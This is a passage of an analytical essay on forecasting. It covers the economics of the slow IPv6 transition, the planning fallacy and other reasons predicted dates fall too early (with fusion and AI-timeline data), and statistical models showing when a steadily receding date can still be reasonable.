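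NAT was also easier to adopt because a network could install it without waiting for anyone else, whereas IPv6 was useful only if others had it too. At first, home routers did the address sharing. Phones on mobile networks don't connect through a home router, so mobile operators had to put sharing equipment inside their own networks. Huston (2022) explains in *Are we there yet?* that every mobile operator needed this equipment to reach the IPv4 internet, with or without IPv6, which made IPv6 "the optional extra".

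### The market in IPv4 addresses

Networks could also buy addresses from organisations that had more than they used. The regional registries began to allow such sales in 2008. Huston reports that the price rose from just under $10 an address before 2016 to between $45 and $60 at the end of 2021. It then fell, partly because Amazon and other large cloud companies had bought what they needed. The average in early January 2026 was about $22, and one block of 262,144 addresses sold for $9 an address.

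Prices have since recovered somewhat. CircleID's *October 2026 IPv4 Market Report*, which the broker IPv4.Global wrote and sponsored, gives average prices that month of about $14 per address in blocks of 65,536 or more and about $24.20 in the smallest blocks. Another broker, Jake Brander, estimates in CircleID's *June IPv4 Trends* that 29.7 million addresses changed hands in the first half of the year, and he says a bull market is returning. Brokers benefit from the impression of a rising market, and Brander's total for 2025, 58.1 million, is far above the 33 million that Huston counted.

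IPv6 adoption lowers the price of IPv4 addresses, which weakens the push towards IPv6 that some people expected from rising prices. As a network moves more traffic to IPv6, it needs fewer shared IPv4 addresses, so demand falls. Each network that adopts IPv6 therefore makes it a little cheaper for the others to stay on IPv4.

Owners also lease out addresses. Ipregistry's *The IPv4 Market at Mid-2026* (2026) gives an average sale price of $20.04 and a rent of about $0.59 a month, so an address costs about 34 months' rent. Buyers who expected IPv4 to stay scarce for decades would normally pay more than that. The low price may mean buyers expect rents to fall, but it may also reflect brokers' fees and the risk that addresses will sit idle.

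### Why mobile networks moved first

Running IPv4 and IPv6 together (dual stack) was impractical on 3G mobile networks because of the way operators paid for them. With 4G, operators could run both protocols at no extra cost, and they began installing it at about the time the central pool of IPv4 addresses ran out. They were also adding customers quickly.

T-Mobile USA added nearly 42 million subscribers between 2012 and 2018, growing about 13% a year. Kuerbis and Mueller report that the company expected IPv6 to halve its NAT costs. The few large content companies that had turned on IPv6 in 2012 already supplied 60% to 70% of T-Mobile's traffic. T-Mobile avoided dual stack by running only IPv6 between the phone and its core network. Software on the phone converts the traffic of older apps to IPv6, and equipment at the edge of the network converts it back for websites that have only IPv4. T-Mobile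 reused its existing NAT equipment for this, so it needed no new capital spending. But in early 2017 it twice had to switch iPhones back from IPv6-only service when large customers could not reach some websites.

In India, the mobile operator Reliance Jio led the move to IPv6, and its rivals followed. India has 0.03 IPv4 addresses per person and the United States has 4.67, so an Indian operator signing up customers by the million could not have given each one an IPv4 address. Jio also bought IPv4 addresses, more than two million in Kuerbis and Mueller's data, because its customers still had to reach the IPv4 internet.

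### A model of one operator

Kuerbis and Mueller compare the cost of growing on IPv4 (buying addresses and running NAT) with the cost of growing on IPv6 (setting it up and staying compatible with IPv4). A small model with mostly invented numbers shows how the choice depends on growth.

Suppose an operator has one million subscribers and an IPv4 address for each. New subscribers must share, ten to an address. Renting an address costs $7 a year, close to the Ipregistry rate, so each new subscriber costs $0.70 for the address and, say, $2 for NAT equipment, or $2.70 in all. Running IPv6 as well costs a flat $1 million a year, but the share of traffic that uses IPv6, p, no longer needs NAT. If N is the number of subscribers who share addresses, the yearly costs are:

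IPv4 only = $2.70 × N

Dual stack = $1,000,000 + $2.70 × N × (1 − p)

Dual stack is cheaper when the number of subscribers, N, is greater than 1,000,000 ÷ (2.70 × p), where p is the share of traffic that uses IPv6. If half of the traffic uses IPv6, dual stack is cheaper above about 740,000 subscribers.

| Operator | Sharing subscribers after ten years | IPv4 only, per year | Dual stack, per year | When dual stack becomes cheaper |
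|---|---|---|---|---|
| No growth | 0 | $0 | $1.00 million | Never |
| 2% growth | 219,000 | $0.59 million | $1.30 million | After 28 years |
| 5% growth | 629,000 | $1.70 million | $1.85 million | After about 11 years |
| 13% growth | 2.39 million | $6.47 million | $4.23 million | After about 4½ years |
| No growth and no addresses of its own | 1 million | $2.70 million | $2.35 million | At once |

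The operator in the first row can sensibly ignore IPv6 indefinitely. Saku Ytti, a network engineer, described this position on the NANOG list in 2026, writing that for a network with enough IPv4 addresses, IPv6 is "just a cost to me, with no upside".

The result also depends on how widely others have adopted IPv6. If only a tenth of traffic used IPv6, dual stack would not pay for itself until 3.7 million subscribers shared addresses, and the operator growing at 13% would wait nearly 13 years instead of 4½. With almost no IPv6 traffic, as in the 2000s, it would not pay for itself at any realistic rate of growth. Address prices matter less because many subscribers share each address. Tripling the rent would lower the threshold only from 740,000 subscribers to about 490,000.

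### Why countries differ so much

Under the model, IPv6 should spread first where operators are growing and have few addresses. India fits, and so does the United States, where adoption stalled at about half. Western Europe does not fit the model. Spain has about half as many IPv4 addresses per person as France, but a far smaller share of its users have IPv6.

Kuerbis and Mueller compared IPv6 adoption with economic data for up to 215 economies between 2015 and 2017. Adoption was higher in richer countries (a correlation of 0.50, where 1 is a perfect match) and lower where a few companies dominated fixed broadband (−0.35) or mobile service (−0.27). They found no relationship with growth in fixed or mobile subscriptions, which does not fit well with a theory that growth is the main driver.

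They answer that companies make these decisions and national averages hide their choices. Among the four largest operators in a single country, IPv6 capability could range from 0% to 80%. In Belgium, three of the four largest adopted it at about the same time, reportedly after talks with the regulator, while the fourth had no IPv6 capability. This defence is reasonable, but it means the national data cannot confirm the theory.

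### Does the transition still matter?

In 2022 Huston still argued that growth would make reliance on IPv4 less and less tenable. In the 2024 APNIC article he revised that view, arguing that the internet now relies on names where it used to rely on addresses. Companies keep copies of their websites and videos in many places close to users. The domain name system, which translates names into addresses, directs each user to a nearby copy. The user's browser then sends the name of the site, so thousands of sites can share one address, and a security certificate tied to the name proves that the site is genuine. If neither users nor websites need an address of their own, IPv6 solves a problem that the internet has largely worked around. Huston expects that people may soon stop caring when the transition will end.

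Google's measure of IPv6 use passed 50% in March 2026, which supporters of IPv6 see as vindication. LACNIC, the address registry for Latin America and the Caribbean, distributes IPv6 addresses and promotes their use. It describes the milestone as a historic turning point and argues that NAT inside providers' networks adds delay and cost, which it calls a "NAT tax", but its article includes no measurements of either. It also concludes that most smartphones and home routers in its region already use IPv6, but this does not follow from a worldwide figure.

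Huston's argument better fits the reasons for adopting IPv6. T-Mobile moved to IPv6 to make NAT cheaper, and its customers did not need unique addresses. Many websites have IPv6 only because their hosting company turned it on for them. According to CircleID's *IPv6 Growth Remains Concentrated Among Major Infrastructure Providers*, 54% of 5.3 million website hosts supported both protocols in August 2026, largely because of a small group of hosting companies.

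But operators with few addresses and many new customers have reason to care, because IPv6 saves them money. Huston himself wrote in January 2026 that NAT cannot absorb growth forever. He expects the internet to split into separate parts, although he calls this opinion cynical and perhaps jaded. In *The hidden standards war* (2020), the journal version of their study, Kuerbis and Mueller forecast a "mixed world" of both protocols for the foreseeable future, and so far they have been right.

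### What would count as finished?

In 2022, panelists at a registry meeting discussed when the transition would end, and their answers ranged from at least another decade to another quarter of a century. They may have differed partly because they defined the end differently. Huston lists several definitions, and others appear in the debate.

| The transition is complete when | Where it stood |
|---|---|
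| Every user can use IPv6 | Between 42% and 50% in spring 2026, depending on who measures |
| Every public website works over IPv6 | 47% of the top 1,000 sites in 2024; about 30% of a million high-ranking domains in March 2026 |
| A provider can offer a full service with no IPv4 at all | Not yet; even T-Mobile translates for IPv4-only sites |
| IPv4 addresses lose their value | About $14 to $24 each in October 2026 |
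| Nobody sends IPv4 traffic | About 65% of China's traffic was still IPv4 in June 2026 |

Huston favours the third, because a provider that no longer needs IPv4 can drop it even if some people still use it. The last may never happen, since the IETF assumed in its 1990s criteria that some IPv4 machines would remain "effectively forever". Price alone is an unreliable test, because the average price of an IPv4 address fell by about half during 2025 without allowing any large provider to drop IPv4.

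The transition could also end before everyone has moved. Huston thinks that once enough networks have IPv6, the stragglers will no longer be able to hold up the rest, but he does not say what share would be enough. Ytti proposed that Amazon, Facebook, Google and Microsoft jointly promise to stop accepting IPv4 in 15 or 20 years. That would give other networks a reason to include IPv6 in their next round of upgrades. Beecher (2026) replied on the same list that nobody can know which companies will matter by then.

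## Why do forecasters give dates that are too early?

Nobody has built a fusion power plant, so every fusion forecast whose date has passed was too early, and none can yet be shown to have been too late. The fusion record therefore can't show by itself that forecasters lean towards early dates. IPv6 forecasters missed in both directions. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared the predictions of a group of artificial intelligence (AI) experts with events and found that they had expected six milestones too early and six too late. Finished projects give better evidence of a lean, because their forecasts can be compared with the results.

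### The planning fallacy

Scientists and writers often underestimate how long a project will take, even after missing many earlier deadlines. In *Intuitive Prediction*, the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1977) called this the planning fallacy. They argued that planners tend to estimate from the steps of the project itself, even when they know how long similar projects took. Kahneman later called this the inside view, and estimating from similar projects the outside view.

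The inside view leaves out most of what can go wrong. A building opens on time only if there is no strike, no late delivery and no freak weather. If ten independent mishaps each have a 10% chance of happening, the chance of at least one is 65%, but a planner who considers them one at a time can dismiss each as unlikely. People who add a margin for delay usually add too little, because they start from the planned date and stay too close to it. Kahneman and Tversky noted that the error often occurs even when planners are penalized for low estimates, so wishful thinking and salesmanship can't be the whole cause.

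In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Kahneman describes leading a team in the 1970s that was writing a textbook on decision making for Israeli schools. After about a year, the members privately wrote down how long a finished draft would take, and their answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. Kahneman then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how similar teams had done. Fox, who had just given much the same estimate as everyone else, replied that about 40% of them never finished and that none of the others took less than seven years. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later. Kahneman regards the accuracy of Fox's second answer as a fluke.

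The best-known measurement is in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994). The researchers telephoned 37 psychology students who were close to finishing their honours theses and asked when they expected to submit, and when they would submit if everything went as well as possible or as badly as possible. The students who finished took 55.5 days on average.

| What the students estimated | Average estimate | Share who finished by then |
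|---|---|---|
| Everything goes as well as possible | 27.4 days | 10.8% |
| Most accurate prediction | 33.9 days | 29.7% |
| Everything goes as badly as possible | 48.6 days | 48.7% |

Four more students had not submitted two semesters later, so the true average delay was longer. The estimates were still informative, because students who predicted later dates generally finished later (a correlation of 0.77).

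In a later experiment, students recalled that they usually finished assignments only a day before the deadline, then predicted that they would finish the next one much earlier. Those who finished late tended to blame temporary causes specific to that assignment. Fusion researchers similarly attribute missed dates to a budget cut in one decade and to ITER's political division of work in another. Each explanation may be correct, but a forecaster who treats every past delay as a special case will not allow for the next one.

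Outside observers are not necessarily better forecasters. Buehler and colleagues told 123 other students about someone else's assignment and asked when that person would finish. The people doing the work had predicted 5.5 days, the observers predicted 8.5, and the true average was 6.8. The observers overestimated the time and were no more accurate.

All of this evidence comes from tasks that lasted days or weeks and were of a kind the students had done before. Kahneman and Tversky accepted that some forecasts have little or no past record to draw on, such as the date of a cure for leukaemia. The same is true of the date of the first fusion power station, although forecasters can draw on the record of other large, complicated construction projects.

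It is possible to work out how far a steady underestimate would move a date. Suppose forecasters always underestimate the remaining time by the same factor, k. The horizon is then the true remaining time divided by k, so it shrinks by 1/k years for each year that passes, and

slip rate = 1 − 1/k

The thesis students took 1.64 times as long as they predicted, which corresponds to a slip rate of 0.39. Kahneman's team took four times as long, a slip rate of 0.75. The two straight-line trends in Takeda's survey of fusion forecasts had slip rates of 0.57 and 0.75, so forecasters would have to be underestimating the wait by factors of 2.3 and 4. Those errors are large but within the range of ordinary experience. The planning fallacy can therefore explain a date that slips while the wait gradually shortens, but not a technology that stays 30 years away, because that requires a slip rate of 1, which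 no finite factor gives.

### Adding up the stages

Planners often divide a long programme into stages, estimate each one and add up the estimates. If each estimate is the stage's most likely duration, the total can be much too low even when every estimate is right. A stage that will most likely take five years can't finish more than five years early, but it can finish 20 years late, so its average duration is longer than its most likely one.

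Suppose a programme has five successive stages, each with a 20% chance of taking 3 years, a 50% chance of taking 5 and a 30% chance of taking 13. The most likely duration of a stage is 5 years, but the average is 0.2 × 3 + 0.5 × 5 + 0.3 × 13 = 7 years. A planner who adds the most likely durations promises the result in 25 years, but the average for the whole programme is 35. If the delays are independent, the programme has only a 17% chance of finishing within 25 years, because a single 13-year stage almost always pushes the total past 25.

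The planner's date then slips steadily. The first stage takes seven years on average, after which the planner estimates 20 years for the remaining four stages. The forecast date has moved from year 25 to year 27, a slip rate of 2/7, or about 0.29.

The result is worse if the five pieces of work are done at the same time and the plant needs all of them. The planner would say 5 years, but there is an 83% chance that at least one piece takes 13 years, and the average wait for the slowest is 11.7 years. Designers of a fusion plant face this problem too, because the plant needs a good enough plasma, a tritium-breeding layer and durable walls.

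This mistake is common among professional estimators. For *Fallacies and biases when adding effort estimates*, the software researcher Magne Jørgensen paid 44 software companies to estimate a project. Thirty-two of them added single figures that they either left undefined or described as most likely values, and only two added averages. Jørgensen also found that in past work, the average effort was 1.42 times the most likely figure across 42 software projects and 1.16 times across 440 small programming tasks. Companies adding up most likely figures in those settings would overrun by about 42% and 16%, even if every estimate were correct. These figures are for hours of work, and calendar delays could be larger or smaller.

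Adding estimates can also produce overestimates, as Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen (2022) showed in *When 2 + 2 should be 5*. Someone who adds up the worst case for every task gets a total that is far too high, because the tasks rarely all go wrong at once.

David Rose's 1968 fusion forecast added two stages in this way. But at a slip rate of 0.29, adding stages explains only part of the movement in fusion dates. Planners can also add only the stages they know about. If a team discovers a new five-year stage every time it completes one, the horizon never falls.

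### Deliberate underestimates

The psychologists assume that planners believe their own dates, but Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects at Oxford, thinks many don't. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002), in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, compared the forecast and final costs of 258 transport projects worth $90 billion. Costs exceeded the forecast in 86% of them. The average overrun was 28% overall, 44.7% for railways, 33.8% for bridges and tunnels, and 20.4% for roads.

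Flyvbjerg and colleagues argued that honest forecasters would overestimate costs about as often as they underestimated them, and that their errors would shrink with experience. The actual errors were mostly underestimates and persisted for decades, so they concluded that lying was the best explanation. They thought the lower figure for roads might reflect weaker incentives to lie, since most US highway money reaches the states by formula, whereas promoters of a railway or a bridge often have to win a vote. They also wrote that they had no final proof, which would require asking many forecasters about their intentions.

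Some people have admitted that cost estimates are deliberately low. Flyvbjerg (2021), in *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management*, quotes an engineer who told a consultant that "if we gave the true expected outcome costs nothing would be built". The architect Jean Nouvel said that in France the first budget is often a sum that politicians can accept, and that in three cases out of four that sum doesn't correspond to anything technical.

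In a 2003 exchange with Flyvbjerg in the Harvard Business Review, Kahneman and the business scholar Dan Lovallo defended the view that forecasters make honest errors. They questioned the assumption that experts learn from their own mistakes and other people's. The thesis students support their view, since they gave early dates even though they gained nothing by it. Kahneman and Lovallo had argued in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* that decision makers treat each problem as unique and so neglect statistics on past cases.

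Errors that mostly run in one direction are also weaker evidence of lying than they look. Adding up the most likely cost of each part of a project produces them without any intent to deceive, and so does choosing among honest estimates. Suppose three teams each need 30 years and estimate 20, 30 and 40. If the funder picks the team that estimated 20, the project will run ten years late, although nobody lied and the estimates were right on average.

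The balance between cost overruns and underruns varies by country. *Characteristics of Cost Overruns for Dutch Transport Infrastructure Projects* (2013) found that overruns in the Netherlands were about as common as underruns, although projects still cost 16.5% more than forecast on average. Most projects came in under budget during construction, so the increases came mainly between the decision to build and the start of work. Promoters who hide costs until they have approval would produce that pattern, but so would plans that grow as engineers fill in the details.

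Flyvbjerg and Kahneman kept discussing the question in private and agreed that honest optimism and deliberate distortion both play a part. They thought optimism dominates when little is at stake, and distortion becomes more important as political pressure rises. Kahneman later wrote that errors in a first budget "are not always innocent". But honest optimists also have the most to be optimistic about in big, politically important projects, so overruns on those projects can't show which cause was stronger.

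Flyvbjerg's 2002 data cover cost overruns rather than delays. *Quantitative Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis of Nuclear Waste Storage* (2019) traces both to bad luck or error, optimism and strategic misrepresentation. If projects ran late by the same percentage as they went over budget, the 28% overrun would correspond to a slip rate of 0.22, and the 44.7% overrun for railways to 0.31. Fusion dates have slipped about two or three times as fast.

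### Promises that bind

Sociologists of technology study the effects of forecasts, whether or not the forecasters believe them, in a field called the sociology of expectations. In their account, researchers attract money by promising a result by a certain date, and the funder writes that promise into the programme's goals. The researchers then have to present plans that fit the date, because a later one would put their budget at risk, and rival groups have to offer something as good. This makes it hard for anyone to name a later year, even if no one lies.

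The American fusion programme in 1980 fits this description because an official's ten-year promise and the law that set a target for a working plant came within months of each other. If a promise's date is fixed, its wording can change instead, as happened with Helion's promise for 2028.

Broken promises also harm the whole field. The physicist Manheimer warned that when rapid efforts fail "the harm done to the fusion project could be immeasurable". The sociologists' account describes well how a date stays in use after people have stopped believing in it, but it does not predict how many years away a date will be. It would also be hard to refute, because a kept promise would fit it equally well.

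### Who makes the forecasts

People who join a field tend to think it will succeed fairly soon, since someone who expects fusion in 200 years is unlikely to spend a career on it. Those who lead laboratories or found companies probably believe this more strongly. If these people make the forecasts, published dates can be too early even when everyone is honest. Suppose physicists' private estimates are spread evenly between 10 and 90 years, with an average of 50, and only those who estimate 30 or less go into fusion. The average estimate within the field is then 20 years.

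The best data on this come from predictions of human-level AI, meaning machines that can do the full range of human mental work. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, commissioned a collection of public predictions, and the research group AI Impacts removed duplicates and doubtful entries, leaving 65. In AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, the median date in predictions made since 2000 was 2033 for researchers who worked directly on human-level AI and 2051 for other AI researchers.

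People who volunteer predictions also differ from people who answer surveys, and sometimes give earlier dates. AI Impacts compared seven surveys with public statements by similar groups. Three surveys gave dates 7, 11 and 23 years later than the statements, three fell within the statements' range, and one was 2 years earlier. According to AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*, all six pre-1980 predictions in its collection put human-level AI less than 30 years away, while the median answer in a 1970s survey of researchers was 50 years. That survey offered no options between 20 and 50 years, so the true gap may have been smaller.

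These comparisons are based on small groups of 13 and 16 researchers, and they can't show which group is right. People who work directly on a technology may expect it sooner because they are enthusiasts or because they know something that others don't.

Selection could also keep the predicted date the same number of years away. Researchers who lose faith leave the field or stop giving interviews, and newcomers who think success is near take their place, so at any time the field's spokespeople are likely to expect success within their own careers. Manheimer (2024), in *Fusion*, reports that the scientists who publicly doubt the companies' ten-year dates are mostly experienced fusion researchers who have retired and "have no bosses or sponsors they must please". Manheimer is one of them, and wants the funding to go to a different approach. This observation also fits the incentive explanation,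 since working scientists may keep their doubts to themselves.

### Dates within the forecaster's lifetime

Forecasters may also have a more personal motive. Under the Maes-Garreau hypothesis, they predict that a technology will arrive in their lifetime because they hope to benefit from it. Pattie Maes, a researcher at MIT, noticed that some male colleagues hoped to escape death by copying their minds into computers. For a talk in Austria in 1993, she plotted the dates they had predicted for this against the years in which they would turn 70, and the years matched. Maes did not keep the data, and the account relies on the memory of a colleague, Rodney Brooks. Kevin Kelly, the editor who named the hypothesis after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau, repeated the exercise for predictions of superhuman AI in The Technium's *The Maes-Garreau Point*. Half of the dates fell within the forecaster's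 lifetime, assuming they all lived to 100.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested the idea that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives. They used the original version of the AI collection, which held 257 predictions, 95 of them with dates, and could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55. Only 12 of these forecasters (22%) had named a year within five years of their own expected death. In the cleaned data, the correlation between a forecaster's age and the predicted wait is −0.017, so older forecasters predicted practically the same wait as younger ones, rather than the much shorter wait the idea implies.

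This is good evidence against the strong form of the hypothesis for human-level AI. The weak form, that the date falls within the forecaster's lifetime, is hard to test, because any middle-aged person who says "20 years" satisfies it. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* points out that the motive should be strongest for technologies that could save the forecaster's life, and human-level AI is not obviously one of them. Fusion power is an even weaker candidate.

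Armstrong and Sotala found more support for another saying, that AI is always 15 to 25 years away. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 34% put AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 39% of the 33 by non-experts. One explanation they discuss is that such a date is near enough to make the forecaster's work seem important, but too far off for anyone to disprove during the forecaster's career. This motive could produce a slip rate of 1, because the most convenient date would always be the same number of years away.

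Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts was mistaken. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the public data had no column for expertise. The two had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority instead of a model or an argument. Several people, including Brooks and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, were counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong regrouped the predictions by each forecaster's actual field.

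| Forecasters | Horizon of 10 to 25 years | Horizon over 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on human-level AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

These data therefore don't support the claim that experts and laypeople make the same predictions. Every group except "others" still favored dates 10 to 25 years away, though AI researchers who were not working on human-level AI did so only weakly. The number of years until the predicted date also changed little with the year of the prediction (a correlation of 0.13), which fits the saying "always N years away", but most of the predictions were made within 20 years of one another.

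### Missing knowledge and other people's decisions

Most of these explanations fit the history of fusion. ITER and the ignition campaign at Livermore ran late despite their funding, as we would expect from the planning fallacy. Officials and company founders gave many of the other dates while asking for money. Companies also give earlier dates than public laboratories do, which fits both selection and incentives. Because all these causes make forecasts too early, we can't tell from the missed dates how much each contributed.

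None of these explanations covers ignorance of the physics. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish work that needs only effort and money, which they call grind, from work that needs a new idea. They think people predict grind fairly well, at least when they are not doing the work themselves, and cite the thesis experiments for this. But the outside observers in those experiments were no more accurate than the people doing the work. The distinction is still useful for fusion, which needed both kinds of work. John Nuckolls's first estimate of the laser energy needed for ignition was wrong because his calculation included too little physics, so a more modest temperament or a more careful sum of stages would not have corrected it. Fusion could stay 20 or 30 years away for long periods because physicists found new problems as they solved the ones they knew about.

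IPv6 needed no scientific breakthrough, and large providers could switch it on fairly quickly once they decided to. Most of the delay came before anyone started work, so people's habit of underestimating how long their own tasks will take explains little of it. The Maes-Garreau hypothesis doesn't apply, and incentives to exaggerate were mild. The Internet Society promoted IPv6 and made an overoptimistic forecast, but no large budget depended on the date. Selection may have somewhat affected RTI's forecast of 2005, since it drew on interviews largely with companies that make or run networks.

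The main error of IPv6's designers was to expect a shared shortage of addresses to make every network upgrade, when each network would compare only its own costs and gains. Data on how long similar upgrades take would not have revealed this error, because the data would have come from networks that had already chosen to upgrade. Forecasters needed to ask what each network stood to gain from upgrading, and when.

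## Can a date that keeps receding be a reasonable forecast?

Optimism, salesmanship and selection all lead people to name dates that are too early. But a forecaster without these faults might still have to push a date back every year until the event happened. In a discussion of predictions of superhuman AI on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, one commenter on the post *The Curve of Capability* called a date that keeps moving into the future a potential warning sign. Another replied that people do always put fusion 25 years off, but that an atom of promethium-145 that has yet to decay is also expected, every year, to last another 25 years.

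### A constant yearly chance

Promethium-145 is a radioactive form of a rare metal. Its atoms do not age. Each has a chance of just under 4% of decaying in the next year, whether it formed yesterday or a century ago, so its hazard rate, λ, is constant. The chance that an atom is still intact after t years is e^(−λt). The median wait, N, is the time at which that chance reaches one half:

e^(−λN) = 1/2, so N = ln 2 ÷ λ ≈ 0.693 ÷ λ

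For promethium-145 this comes to about 18 years, which is its half-life. Now suppose that an atom has already lasted s years. To find its chance of lasting another t years, divide the chance of lasting s + t years by the chance of lasting s:

e^(−λ(s + t)) ÷ e^(−λs) = e^(−λt)

The s has dropped out, so the median wait is 18 years again. A physicist who had to name a year for one atom in 2000 would say 2018. If the atom was still there in 2018, the physicist would say 2036. The slip rate is 1, and the physicist has made no mistake. (The commenter's 25 years is roughly the average wait, 1/λ, which is longer than the median because a few atoms last a very long time.)

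Another commenter replied that physicists expect the forecast decay date of a promethium atom to keep receding. If they had predicted that a sample would decay by a fixed time, kept postponing the date and never changed their hypotheses, the commenter would be "very worried about the state of physics". The reply is a good one, because physicists know in advance that an atom's age makes no difference and have tested this on enormous numbers of atoms. Fusion forecasters mostly based their dates on a programme of research and construction, which is a different kind of reasoning.

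### Seventy years without fusion

Still, if fusion had a constant yearly chance of success, the chance of no success would halve every N years. After 70 years, roughly the time since Bhabha's 1955 forecast, it would be 2^(−70/N), which measures how badly the record fits that assumption.

| Constant median wait | Hazard rate per year | Chance of no success in 70 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 6.9% | 0.8% |
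| 20 years | 3.5% | 9% |
| 30 years | 2.3% | 20% |
| 50 years | 1.4% | 38% |

Someone who has always put fusion 30 years away has been unlucky, but not unusually so. In 1955, this forecaster gave a 20% chance that fusion would take more than 70 years, while an extreme sceptic was certain it would. It has taken that long, so the record favours the sceptic by a factor of five. An onlooker who initially thought the two equally likely to be right should now give the forecaster about one chance in six. That is weak evidence against the forecaster, and the record would favour a less extreme sceptic by even less.

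Against someone who has always said 10 years, the factor is 128, and the onlooker should give that forecaster less than a 1% chance of being right. A single miss is weak evidence. In 2010 Ed Moses, then director of the National Ignition Facility, said in a talk that its laser approach could produce "clean fusion power this decade", according to Long Now's *A fusion breakthrough a lesson on the pace of progress*. If Moses meant a median of ten years, missing it was as likely as losing one coin toss, whereas the factor of 128 comes from losing seven in a row.

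### When nobody knows the yearly chance

Physicists had to learn the hazard rate even for promethium. According to the National Nuclear Data Center, F. D. S. Butement's 1951 discovery paper put the half-life at approximately thirty years, well above today's figure. Physicists could correct that estimate by measuring more atoms. There is only one first fusion plant to wait for, so a forecaster has to learn the rate mainly from how long the wait has lasted.

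Suppose a forecaster thinks that the yearly chance is constant but doesn't know what it is. The forecaster spreads belief over the possible values of λ in proportion to e^(−30λ), which statisticians call a gamma distribution with shape 1 and rate 30 years. It is roughly the belief of someone who has seen one comparable success in 30 years. The chance of no success in t years is the average of e^(−λt) over all these values:

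∫ 30e^(−30λ) × e^(−λt) dλ = 30 ÷ (30 + t)

This equals one half when t is 30, so the median wait at the start is 30 years. After t years without success, the forecaster multiplies the belief in each λ by e^(−λt), the chance of no success in t years at that λ. The result is proportional to e^(−(30 + t)λ), the same distribution with 30 + t in place of 30. The median wait is now 30 + t years, which is 50 years after 20 years of failure and 100 years after 70. The forecast date therefore moves back two years for each year that passes, a slip rate of 2.

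High values of the success rate λ become less plausible because they would probably have produced a success by now. In *The Lindy Effect*, a paper on things that seem likely to last longer the longer they have lasted, Ord (2023) stresses that the observer's information has changed but the thing itself need not have.

The wait grows more slowly if the forecaster starts with firmer beliefs. With a gamma distribution of shape 4 and the same initial median of 30 years, the median wait after 70 years of failure is about 43 years. It stays at 30 only for a forecaster who was certain of the hazard rate from the start, and nobody had grounds for such certainty about fusion. If the only news for 70 years was that no plant had appeared, a reasonable forecaster should now expect a wait longer than 30 years.

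There was other news, and knowledge builds up, so the yearly chance may well have risen. Ord shows that the expected wait can grow even then. Suppose the yearly chance rises in proportion to the programme's age, and the forecaster treats every rate of increase up to some maximum as equally likely. In the long run, the median further wait is about 0.41 times the wait so far, or 29 years after a 70-year wait. The wait stops growing if the yearly chance rises exponentially, and its growth fades if the forecaster is sure that the chance is above some minimum.

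### Forecasting from elapsed time alone

In Turchi's version of the joke, the wait equals the age of the programme. Turchi called fusion a "self-similar problem", in which the elapsed time is the only time scale. This is the gamma model without the initial 30 years, so the median wait equals the elapsed time, t. Two older arguments give almost the same result.

In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace considered an urn holding an unknown mixture of black and white balls. Someone repeatedly draws a ball and puts it back, and the first n balls are all white. If every mixture was equally likely at the start, the chance that the next ball is black is 1/(n + 2), a result known as Laplace's rule of succession. If each year without fusion counts as a white ball, then after 70 years the chance of success next year is 1 in 72, and the run of failures has about an even chance of lasting another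 70 years.

Laplace's rule works on separate draws, but time has no natural division into draws. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, imagine two seismologists who have watched a region for a decade without an earthquake. One counts the decade as a single draw and gets a 2/3 chance of no earthquake in the next decade. The other counts ten yearly draws and gets 11/21, or 52%. They disagree because the rule gives the first draw a 50% chance of success, however long a draw lasts. With yearly draws, the rule would have given fusion a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research.

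Sevilla and Erdil revise Laplace's rule so that the forecast doesn't depend on the unit of time. After T years without success, the chance of none in the next t years is T/(T + t), which gives Turchi's median wait of T. They warn that this does badly when there is good reason to expect a long wait but the record is still short, as with fusion in the 1950s. A report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy on when human-level AI will arrive found "severe problems" with Laplace's rule for a similar reason, and let the forecaster choose the chance of success in the first trial. The gamma model does the same. It amounts to Laplace's rule with 31 in place of 2, which makes the chance of success in the first year 1 in 31, and even that may be too high. A commenter in a forum discussion, *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)*, listed some of the best examples of quick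 technical progress and found that they took more than 50 years on average to reach the milestone, not counting failed projects.

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. He reasoned that nothing was special about the timing of his visit, so the visit had a 50% chance of coming during the middle half of the Wall's existence. At the start of that middle half, the Wall's future is three times as long as its past, and at the end it is a third as long. The Wall therefore had a 50% chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years, and it fell 20 years later. *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (Gott, 1993) gives the general argument. People have waited about 70 years for fusion, so the same reasoning gives a 50% chance that the wait will last between 23 and 210 more years, with a median of 70.

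Gott tested the method on the 313 world leaders in power on the day the 1993 paper appeared. He reports in *Space Longevity* that the remaining time in office fell inside the 95% range for 94.55% of them, assuming that none served past 100. Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, was unimpressed by such successes because the ranges are so wide that anyone could make predictions that succeed. The 95% range for fusion would run from under two years to about 2,700 years.

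Caves made a more basic objection, arguing that the moment of observation is no longer random once the observer knows how old something is. If an excited atom with an average life of 20 minutes has lasted 15, Gott's rule gives it a one in five chance of lasting another hour. The true chance is 5%, and the 15 minutes are irrelevant. The rule also gives a woman celebrating her 50th birthday a one in three chance of living past 150. Caves argued that the observer should instead keep their earlier expectations and rule out the durations that have already passed. This gives Gott's answer only if nothing is known about how long such things usually take.

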